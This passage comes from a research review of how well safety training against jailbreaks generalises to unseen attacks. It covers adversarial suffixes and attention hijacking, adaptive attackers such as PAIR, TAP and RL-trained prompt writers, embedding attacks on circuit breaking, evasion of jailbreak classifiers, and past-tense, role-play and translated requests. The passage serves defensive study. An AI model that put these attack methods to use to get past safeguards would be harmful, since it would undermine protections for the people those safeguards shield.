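| Plain requests, persuasion and PAIR, averaged | 0.429 → 0.063 | 0.495 → 0.056 |

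The JailbreakBench test here used 100 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, despite its name, so it doesn't measure resistance to unseen attacks. The other row averages results for plain requests and two attacks, so it doesn't show the result for each attack. The closest competing methods, which train on written reasoning without CRAFT's contrastive loss, scored 0.071 and 0.061 in that row, so CRAFT's lead is small.

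The researchers also tested CRAFT against GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN. They report that safety in the final answers improved by 85.9%. These are CRAFT's most demanding tests, but it isn't clear that the attacks were unseen, because the training collection contains jailbreak prompts.

Another worry about the scores is that StrongREJECT supplied both the training reward and the final measurement. One ablation eases this somewhat by showing that optimizing for the judge was not enough to produce CRAFT's result. Without the contrastive stage and the two rewards that depend on it, Qwen3 still trained against StrongREJECT but scored 0.312 in the mixed test, far worse than the 0.063 it scored with full CRAFT.

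### RAPO

Reasoning can also fail because too little of it deals with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, measured the share of Qwen3 1.7B's reasoning that dealt with safety at three levels of attack complexity. From the lowest level to the highest, that share fell from 55.1% to 24.8% in successful refusals and from 27.2% to 6.4% in successful attacks, while the attack success rate rose from 9% to 58%.

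Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO) trains the model to begin with a safety analysis whose length suits the prompt. The model first learns to imitate such analyses. Reinforcement learning then samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that earn higher rewards. One reward is for an analysis that is neither too thin nor too long, and the other is for the right final decision.

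The training included many jailbreaks. The imitation stage used 400 harmful prompts at three levels of complexity, and the hardest level includes code, ciphers and logical traps. The reinforcement stage used 300 jailbreaks from *WildTeaming at Scale* and 100 plain harmful requests. The main test, WildJailbreak, comes from the same source as those 300 jailbreaks, so its attacks are in-distribution. The training worked very well against them, reducing the attack success rate from 62.3% to 7.4% for Qwen3 8B and from 70.9% to 15.8% for Qwen3 1.7B.

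RAPO's ablations on Qwen3 1.7B also support this view. After the imitation stage, which did not use the WildTeaming prompts, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning on WildTeaming prompts, which come from the same source as the test, lowered the rate to 15.8%. The rate was 22.3% with only the reward for the final decision and 34.4% with only the reward for the analysis. Rewarding correct decisions on familiar kinds of attack seems to have helped more than tailoring the length of the reasoning.

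SorryBench disguises harmful requests in various ways, which makes it a somewhat better test of new attacks. On this benchmark, the rate for Qwen3 1.7B fell from 49.5% to 3.7%. But the disguises overlap with those in RAPO's training, which also include role-play and encoding. Over-refusal rose moderately, with Qwen3 8B answering 99.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest before training and 90.4% after.

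The researchers also ran PAIR and a related method, TAP, which explores several lines of rewording at once. Both methods revise their prompts based on the defended model's replies. After RAPO training, Qwen3 1.7B failed on none of the plain JailbreakBench requests, but PAIR succeeded on 17% of the same benchmark and TAP on 19%. Both attacks used a copy of Qwen3 1.7B without RAPO training as the attacker, which is a very small model for that role.

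## Adversarial suffixes and attackers who adapt to the defence

PAIR and TAP adjust their prompts to the replies of the model under attack. An adversarial suffix is even more specific to one model, because a search algorithm finds it by optimising against that model's weights. A newly trained model may resist a published suffix because the training removed the weakness that suffixes exploit, or only because the weights changed enough that this string no longer works. In the second case, a new search could find another suffix that does.

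### What a suffix does inside the model

Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer. The model predicts the first word of the answer from its representation at the last of these tokens, so this representation strongly influences whether the model refuses. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied how suffixes change this representation in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They used GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to find 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

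Attention is the part of a network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers blocked it between the suffix and the formatting tokens, almost every attack that had succeeded now failed, even if they forced the answer to begin with an agreeable word. When they prefilled a full agreeable opening, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. A suffix therefore does more than make the model start agreeably. This fits with Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which stopped prefilling attacks far better than suffix attacks.

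To measure a suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last formatting token into contributions from the earlier tokens. Write $Y$ for the whole output and $Y_S$ for the suffix's contribution. The suffix's dominance score is

$$\frac{Y_S\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2},$$

and the scores of all the parts of the prompt add up to 1. Suppose that $Y$ is $(10, 0)$, to which the suffix contributes $(8, 1)$, the harmful request $(1, -2)$ and everything else $(1, 1)$. The suffix scores 0.8 and the request 0.1. The request is still in the prompt, but it has little effect on the representation from which the model starts its answer.

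GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests, though there were many exceptions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation also appeared when the researchers measured dominance only on attempts that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of successful attacks.

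The researchers then weakened the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens. On a collection of GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, to 16% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points. But the suffixes in that collection came from searches against the unprotected models, so this tests resistance to old suffixes. The same discovery also helps attackers. On Llama 3.1 8B, searches that took dominance into account found suffixes that worked on 9.5% of requests on average, compared with 2.1% for ordinary GCG.

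### Which suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked when a suffix works on a request it was not optimised for. On each of four small models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

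For each pair, they measured three things relative to the refusal direction: how strongly the request alone pointed along it, how far the suffix pushed the representation the opposite way, and how far the suffix moved it in unrelated directions. They then used a regression to estimate how each measurement related to success. Vicuna, in the second column, is an early open chat model that is easy to jailbreak.

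| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix's push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix's shift in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

A coefficient of $b$ means that raising the measurement by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^b$, if the other measurements are at their averages. For a pair with a 1% chance of success, increasing the push by one standard deviation would raise the chance to about 18% on Qwen, but only to 2.8% on Llama 3.2. The request's alignment with refusal mattered most on Vicuna and had no statistically significant effect on Llama 3.2. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation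 on every model.

These associations are strong partly because the push is so closely tied to the outcome. Ball and colleagues computed it by running the model on the same suffix and request whose success they wanted to explain, and a model whose representation has moved away from the refusal direction is already less likely to refuse. Using the finding to search for suffixes helped less. On Llama 3.2, searches that favoured a larger push succeeded on at most 2.1% of pairs, compared with 1.4% for ordinary searches.

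Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, transferred to Qwen much more often than suffixes found on Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2. A developer who tests a well-defended model with suffixes from a weaker one will therefore tend to see a low attack success rate, whatever the model's real weaknesses are.

Contrastive training adds another reason to be cautious about tests that reuse old suffixes. Circuit breaking and its successors change how the network represents harmful text, so a suffix that pushed the original model away from refusal may push the retrained model in some other direction. The old suffix would then fail even if an attacker could find a new one that works.

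### Why the attacker has to aim at the defended model

Let $s(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to a given request and 0 if it doesn't. Write $A$ for all the attacks that an attacker could use and $T$ for those that a test tries. Then

$$\max_{a\in T}s(a)\le\max_{a\in A}s(a).$$

The test measures the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is the worst case. A test can therefore show that a defence is at least this weak, but it can't rule out that the defence is weaker. A low score is better evidence of robustness the harder the testers searched for the maximum.

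A fixed test set doesn't search for weaknesses in a defence, because its prompts were chosen before the defence existed. A generic search such as GCG does, but its objective may not suit the defence. GCG favours strings that make the model start its response by agreeing. A model with circuit breaking can do that and then produce nonsense, so the search may settle on strings that are no use to the attacker. When Simko and colleagues switched to a search that rewards harmful answers, they broke circuit breaking on Llama 3 8B nearly five times as often, though they still could not break their basic triplet model.

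An adaptive attacker chooses the goal and the method to suit the defence, and can change both when they fail. Only tests with this kind of attacker aim at the worst case, so only a failed adaptive attack is much evidence about it. Even that doesn't prove the defence is secure because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write adversarial suffixes, using examples that had worked on the undefended Llama 2 7B Chat. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator broke that model on 95 of 100 test requests. After they applied circuit breaking to Llama 2, the same generator failed on all 100. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, it broke the defended model on 10, and 65 of roughly 104,000 suffixes worked.

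That is an impressive result for the defence. It shows more than resistance to a published list, since 43 of the 65 suffixes were absent from the generator's training data. But the generator had learned only from the undefended model. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the successful suffixes produced internal representations that circuit breaking's training set did not cover.

Attacks with other goals did far better. FLRT beat circuit breaking on most requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues reached their 100% on HarmBench by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, with rewards based on the defended model's behaviour. This result is evidence against the broader claim that circuit breaking protects against attacks of any kind, but not about gibberish suffixes in particular, because a language model tends to write readable text.

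Their results for other defences give some idea of how much adapting to a defence helps an attacker. MELON, a defence against instructions hidden in documents, runs the model a second time on a harmless task and checks whether it takes the same actions. A persistent search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with knowledge of how it worked, so the search itself accounted for most of the success. RPO, a protective system prompt that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.

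Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle. Attackers can alter an image slightly so that a network mislabels it, and for years leading conferences published defences that variants of simple attacks soon broke. Training on a fixed collection of altered images did not protect networks against new ones. Repeatedly searching for the most damaging alterations against the current version of the network during training did help, but only against the kinds of alteration included in the search. Nasr and colleagues point out that algorithms that use little compute beat people at attacking image classifiers, whereas people are still better than algorithms at attacking language models.

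### Embedding attacks and the defenders' reply

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breaking resisted even embedding attacks, which feed vectors directly into the network. The success rates were 15.7% on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious because in other fields attackers with unlimited access nearly always succeed. They made small changes to the search, without tuning it, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated 20 answers to each request and counted any harmful one as a success, both rates reached 100%.

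The share of requests that got a truly useful answer may be well below 100%. Schwinn and Geisler used the HarmBench judge and found only one mistake when they checked 20 answers by hand, but the same judge scored Simko and colleagues' embedding attacks on the circuit-breaking Llama far higher than StrongREJECT did. Even if the true share is lower, the original claim of strong resistance doesn't hold.

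Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success on the undefended models Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and the original Mistral 7B, so their result doesn't show that circuit breaking introduced a weakness. It does show that, by this measure, the defence gave no protection against an attacker with full access, although its designers had claimed that it did.

An embedding attack requires the model's weights, so Schwinn and Geisler call it an unrealistic threat to models that a company keeps on its own servers. That argument applies to commercial chatbots but not to open models, on which researchers developed and tested nearly all of these contrastive methods. Davies reports that open models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Keeping the weights secret also does not prevent attacks that consist of ordinary text, such as the prompts that Nasr and colleagues generated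 with reinforcement learning.

The argument that circuit breaking makes attacks take more effort is harder to dismiss. Someone with a ready-made supply of suffixes could break the undefended Llama 2 on almost any request but got nearly nothing from the version with circuit breaking. Many people who would misuse a model probably won't train an attacker of their own. Nasr and colleagues do not dispute this. They deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. They object to calling a defence secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day.

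The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a weaker barrier when attackers can share what they find. If every request needs its own search, getting a hundred harmful answers takes a hundred times as much work as getting one. But a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, has to be found only once, and anyone with a copy can use it with almost no effort. Once somebody publishes the attack, the defence may stop working unless the developer quickly notices and repairs the weakness.

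### Refusals and classifiers in deployed models

Companies that run their own models can add protection outside the model. A separate classifier reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. Some classifiers, such as Zou and colleagues' probe, read the main model's internal representations instead of its text. OpenAI added classifiers of this type for GPT-5.6 to detect attempted cyberattacks.

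Classifiers are neural networks too, and an adaptive attacker can search for inputs that fool them. Nasr and colleagues attacked four classifiers that detect jailbreaks or planted instructions, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. The attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, which a commercial service would have no reason to reveal. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

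The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the whole combination. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, puts the improvement that Davies described at 40-fold. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, explains that this was measured by the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. According to Davies, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

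The institute's 2026 results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is long by 2024 standards, but still less than a working day for a small team.

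None of these results separates the model's own refusals from the effect of the classifiers around it, but some of OpenAI's published tests do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the September release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Refusals at this rate stop most single attempts, but another defence is needed to stop a persistent attacker.

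OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further jailbreak tests without the classifiers. One used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models, which makes those older models look worse than they would on a neutral set. The cybersecurity comparison may have the same bias. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This tests unseen attacks more fairly than most academic papers do, though a new attacker may still use familiar tricks.

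The system card's other test is more demanding. Its attackers adjusted their messages over several turns, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers used in training. The model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that its robustness training generalises. The training used prompts from automated attackers, so the result is better evidence for the lesson from image classifiers than for any particular contrastive loss.

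Trained refusals can also disappear from one version of a model to the next. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing the model with its biological classifiers on and off. With them off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening, although the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. With all production safeguards on, every variant refused, so nearly all of the early variant's protection on this task came from outside the model.

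About a week after SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task without the classifiers. The retest used the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, so it shows that OpenAI fixed the known failure, but not how well the new refusals would hold up against an attacker trying to get around them.

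## Role-play and rewording left out of training

OpenAI knew what to repair in GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio had already found the failure. No one can give a developer that help with a style of jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet. Researchers can simulate this situation by training a model on some styles of attack and testing it on others. Role-play and rewording suit this experiment because people have written many variants of them.

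### Eleven styles for training, nine for testing

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Egida by putting 2,949 harmful requests from nine public collections into 20 styles of attack. With the plain requests included, this gave 61,830 prompts. They used eleven styles for training, including nested fiction, distracting extra tasks, bans on certain words, questions in the past tense and requests for a technical report. The other nine, used for testing, were the DAN ("Do Anything Now") personas, seven variants from a tool called FuzzLLM, and a teacher scenario. They also split the topics, training on subjects such as violent crime and hate speech and testing on weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health.

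Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B were trained with DPO. The rejected answer in each pair was an unsafe one from the model itself, and the preferred answer was a safe reply from an unrelated model. Each model was trained on between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. Attack success on the held-out styles fell by 10% to 30%, and every model except Qwen 2.5 7B made most of its improvement in the first 2,000 pairs.

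So a small amount of training, costing $20 or less per model, does carry over to other styles. How much of the effect is lost is unknown, because every test combined unseen styles with unseen topics and there is no matching figure for the trained styles. The trained and unseen styles also aren't fully separate, since the teacher scenario comes from an attack method called ReNeLLM, and two other ReNeLLM variants were in the training set. Meta and Alibaba had also already given these models safety training, which may well have included DAN prompts.

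Success rates varied much more between styles than between topics, and the styles that training worked least well against differed from model to model. Training on a wider range of styles or topics helped in some cases, but not significantly. Adding more examples helped more, but it had drawbacks for some models. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal.

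### One strategy or one group left out

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes that Egida combines. Their prompts were designed to elicit hate speech about one of 16 minority groups using one of four strategies: a persona, an unusual format or encoding, a series of small logical steps, or a request to treat the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. They used DPO to train a Llama model with about a billion parameters, with the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses and Gemini's refusals as the preferred ones.

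One run excluded every logic-exercise prompt, the strategy the model was weakest against, from the training data. The model's defence rate against that strategy, meaning the share of attacks that fail, still rose from 0.06 to 0.39. Another run excluded every prompt about Native Americans, and the defence rate on those prompts rose from 0.32 to 0.73.

The model therefore ended up much safer against attacks on a new target group than against attacks using a new strategy, 61% of which still worked. It is less clear that the training carried over better to the new group. The defence rate rose by 41 percentage points for the group and 33 for the strategy, but the strategy started from a far lower rate, and its odds of a successful defence rose about tenfold, compared with about sixfold for the group. The researchers also left out only one group and one strategy, so a different choice might have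 given a different gap.

There are still good reasons to expect new topics to be easier than new strategies. When Brito and colleagues left out one group, the model had seen all four strategies used against many other groups. The group named in a prompt did not predict whether the model should refuse, so the model could learn to ignore it. When they left out one strategy, the model had only three others to generalize from. Replacing one group with another may also change only a few words of the prompt, while a new strategy changes the whole argument and often the apparent purpose.

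This reasoning also fits the single-category circuit-breaking models based on Llama 3 8B. The topic did not vary within their training data, and their protection depended heavily on it. Variety had only a weak effect in Egida, which counts against the explanation, although Egida's models had all had extensive safety training before the experiment.

Ordinary safety training doesn't guarantee transfer between topics either. Before any extra training, the models tested by Brito and colleagues had defence rates that varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on which group the prompt attacked. Qwen3 32B resisted 31% of prompts attacking Black people, but only 7% of those attacking people with mental disabilities and 8% of those attacking people with physical disabilities.

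The model may instead have done well on the new group because it learned to refuse anything written in one of the four styles. The preferred response in every training pair was a refusal, and the test contained no harmless prompts in the same styles. Such a model would refuse attacks on any group, but it would also refuse a harmless logic exercise.

### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

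WildJailbreak, the dataset described in *WildTeaming at Scale*, addresses this problem with four types of prompt: about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 plain harmless ones that resemble them, 83,000 jailbreaks, and 79,000 harmless prompts built with the same jailbreak tactics. Each jailbreak comes with the refusal written for the plain request it disguises. The harmless prompts that use jailbreak tactics come with helpful answers.

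The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no earlier safety training, on 300,000 general examples with refusals removed. They then added different parts of WildJailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless jailbreak-style prompts the model refused. The DAN prompts came from another collection.

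| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless imitations | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain harmful and jailbreaks | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
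| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

A model trained to refuse only plain harmful requests refused almost all of them but still answered most jailbreaks, as the coverage view predicts. More surprisingly, a model trained to refuse only jailbreaks resisted 99% of them but answered nearly a third of plain harmful requests, apparently because it had learned to recognise a jailbreak's disguise more than the harm in the request.

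The last column supports the same conclusion. Without harmless imitations in training, the models refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. Adding the imitations almost eliminated these refusals and also reduced the success rate of DAN attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%. Teaching a model to answer these harmless prompts makes it harder to jailbreak because the tactics no longer predict the right response. The model has to base its response on the request itself, and what it learns can carry over to a disguise from another source.

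This is some of the best evidence that the choice of contrast affects resistance to unseen attacks. The same pattern appears when the training data also includes plain harmful requests. There, the imitations and the plain harmless prompts together cut DAN's success rate from 36.7% to 14.0%. However, the runs may have differed in how much safety data they used in total, and each row describes a single trained model.

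The DAN test is also only partly new, because the real conversations behind WildJailbreak's tactics probably included similar personas. Even so, DAN attacks succeeded about eight times as often as attacks from WildJailbreak's own test set. The researchers also trained a model on older public safety data, some of it from the DAN collection. DAN attacks succeeded against that model 27.3% of the time. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 67.7% of the time, only slightly less often than against a model trained without safety data.

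### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that putting a harmful request in the past tense, without any persona or story, could be enough to get past a model's refusals. They concluded that such requests fell outside the distribution of the refusal training examples, and that methods including RLHF and DPO did not automatically generalize to them.

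Adding past-tense examples to the training data taught the model to refuse them. Some models already resisted fairly well without such training, including Llama 3 with a system prompt that encouraged refusals. Developers have had this training remedy since 2024, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues included the past tense among Egida's training styles.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast this failure with refusal training's better generalization across languages and some encodings. They hypothesize that a network represents the same idea similarly in two languages, but must represent tenses differently because tense affects meaning. If so, a refusal boundary inside the network could still apply to a translated request but miss one in which a verb has changed tense.

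The meaning of the request may matter as well as its grammar. A question about how people once made a weapon resembles a history question, which models are supposed to answer. Refusing every question about past weapons would stop jailbreaks worded this way, but it would also block legitimate history questions. The model has to distinguish requests for historical accounts from requests for instructions, and it needs examples of both to learn the difference. WildJailbreak's harmless imitations provide this kind of contrast for role-play.

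### Training a model to ignore the disguise

A model that complies with a jailbreak often refuses the same request when it is stated plainly. Consistency training teaches the model to treat the disguised request as it already treats the plain one, rather than showing it which of two answers is better. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

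Write $x$ for the plain request and $\tilde{x}$ for the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) lets the model answer $x$, records the answer $y$, and then minimises

$$-\log\pi(y\mid\tilde{x}).$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model supplies its own target. If the developer later changes what the model should refuse, it can generate new targets without anyone rewriting the answers. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on representations instead. It minimises the average of

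$$\lVert h'(\tilde{x})-h(x)\rVert^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. As before, $h$ comes from the frozen original model and $h'$ from the model in training.

Circuit breaking and the triplet loss push harmful text away from its old representation, while ACT pulls two harmful prompts together. DPO can use the same material as BCT, preferring the answer to the plain request over the answer to the jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues describe this as a variant of BCT that also pushes the model away from its current bad answer.

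The jailbreak experiments used HarmBench requests wrapped in role-play, with text added before or after them, or hidden in long lists of harmless requests. They included only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate on the ClearHarm test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, the rate was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT.

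BCT's lead is evidence against the idea that training representations always protects better than training outputs. The two methods also changed the network differently. In a related experiment on Gemma 3 4B, where the wrapping was a user's mistaken opinion, BCT made the model's answers more consistent while its representations of the plain and wrapped prompts moved further apart. A model can evidently learn to respond to two prompts the same way without representing them the same way. However, ACT is only one kind of representation training, and it cannot be applied to the jailbreak text itself, because the plain prompt contains nothing to match it with.

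The Gemini model trained with BCT was also more cautious, answering 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, against 88.3% after ACT. DPO often stopped at least as many jailbreaks as BCT, but it reduced helpfulness more. Every target answer was a refusal because of how Irpan and colleagues selected their examples, but the consistency loss doesn't require this. A developer could also wrap harmless requests in the same jailbreaks and train the model to keep answering them, which would add the contrast that made such a difference in WildJailbreak. The researchers expected that mixing in suitable harmless data would reduce unnecessary refusals.

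The tests combined kinds of jailbreaks seen in training with new kinds. The headline rates do not separate the two, so the 2.9% rate does not measure transfer to unseen attacks.

### The on-policy version and its adaptive attacker

BCT records its target answers once, before training starts. The method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* lets the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that answer token by token. Training reduces

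$$\log\pi(y_t\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model gives an agreeable first word a probability of 0.6 after the jailbreak, and the frozen copy gives it 0.003 after the plain request. The log-probabilities differ by $\log 200$, or about 5.3, so training strongly discourages that word. If the model then continues with a harmful answer, the frozen copy also scores the later words. Training can therefore correct the model's own mistakes, whereas BCT only trains it on a finished refusal.

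The researchers tested Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With either method, at most 4% of attacks succeeded on new requests in the same format as the training prompts. For a harder test, the researchers trained a separate attacker, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, against each defended model. It had eight sessions per request and could revise its prompt up to five times in each. The table gives the percentage of 83 requests on which it succeeded at least once.

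| Model | Original | BCT | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The BCT figures are uncertain, since the paper's main text gives different figures for the two Qwen models, 12% and 4%. BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little in any case, because training severely damaged the model, cutting its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 90.6% to 6.8%. The on-policy version kept that accuracy at 88.4%, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the same problems from 80.8% to 59.2%.

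Holding an adaptive attacker to one success in 83 requests is a much stronger result than resisting a fixed list of jailbreaks. But the training jailbreaks were all role-play or scenario prompts in the style of PAIR, with no suffixes or ciphers, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind and received more at every round. A 7-billion-parameter attacker is also fairly weak. The result suggests that training on one class of attack can protect a small model against a persistent search within that class, but it provides almost no information about other classes.

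### How different a new style really is

A jailbreak style left out of training may still resemble styles the model was trained on. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded how Mistral 7B represented each one at a middle layer. In a two-dimensional projection, prompts from different families overlapped heavily despite their different wording. Such a projection can hide differences in other dimensions, but the overlap suggests that the model represents some named styles in nearly the same way. That could help explain why adding more styles had so little effect in Egida.

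Kang and colleagues also used the representations to choose training prompts that were as far apart as possible. With 100 jailbreaks in the training data, the model refused 498 of 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 461 when the researchers chose the prompts at random. The gain was consistent but small. Doubling the random prompts from 50 to 100 raised refusals far more, from 125 to 461.

If held-out styles overlap with trained ones, these experiments probably overstate how well refusals would hold against truly new role-play or rewording. None of these studies tested a held-out style with an attacker who kept adapting it to the trained model, so their results on unseen styles are also limited to attackers who don't learn from refusals.

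## Requests in other languages

If a network represents the same idea similarly in two languages, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesized, it should still refuse a harmful request after the request is translated. Tests in 2023 suggested that models often didn't refuse requests translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate and judged GPT-4's answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four low-resource languages. The equivalent figure for four high-resource languages was 11%.

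In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages to create the MultiJail test set. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the requests in English and to 10% on average in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. This average is far below the Zulu figure, but the choice of languages may account for much of the difference, since both studies tested GPT-4 in Bengali and got similar results, 13.3% and 12.7%. (Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource.) Translation also strengthened a popular role-play jailbreak, which worked on GPT-4 28% of the time with English requests and 41% with translated ones.

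### What carries over from English

Some safety training carries over to other languages without any translated data. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each containing a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They gave the models prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, though the number of trained parameters was less than 2% of the model's total.

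The researchers traced much of mGPT's toxic output to 36 of its nearly 200,000 neurons. In many languages, these neurons responded to toxic prompts and made related words more likely. DPO training in English reduced their response, so toxicity fell in all 17 languages. When the researchers manually reduced the same neurons' activation, the average toxicity score dropped from 0.175 to 0.032.

Toxicity fell more in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how accurately the network's representation of a sentence could be used to look up its English translation, and this accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. However, none of the 17 languages was low-resource. Avoiding toxic words may also be easier than refusing, because it doesn't require judging what a request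 is for. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that found little transfer for refusals.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless instructions into 13 languages. They computed a refusal direction from the English versions alone, then changed the models' activity along that direction on requests in the other languages. Refusal rates changed in every language. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions computed from German and Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. These models appear to use one refusal mechanism across many languages.

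### Why refusals still fail

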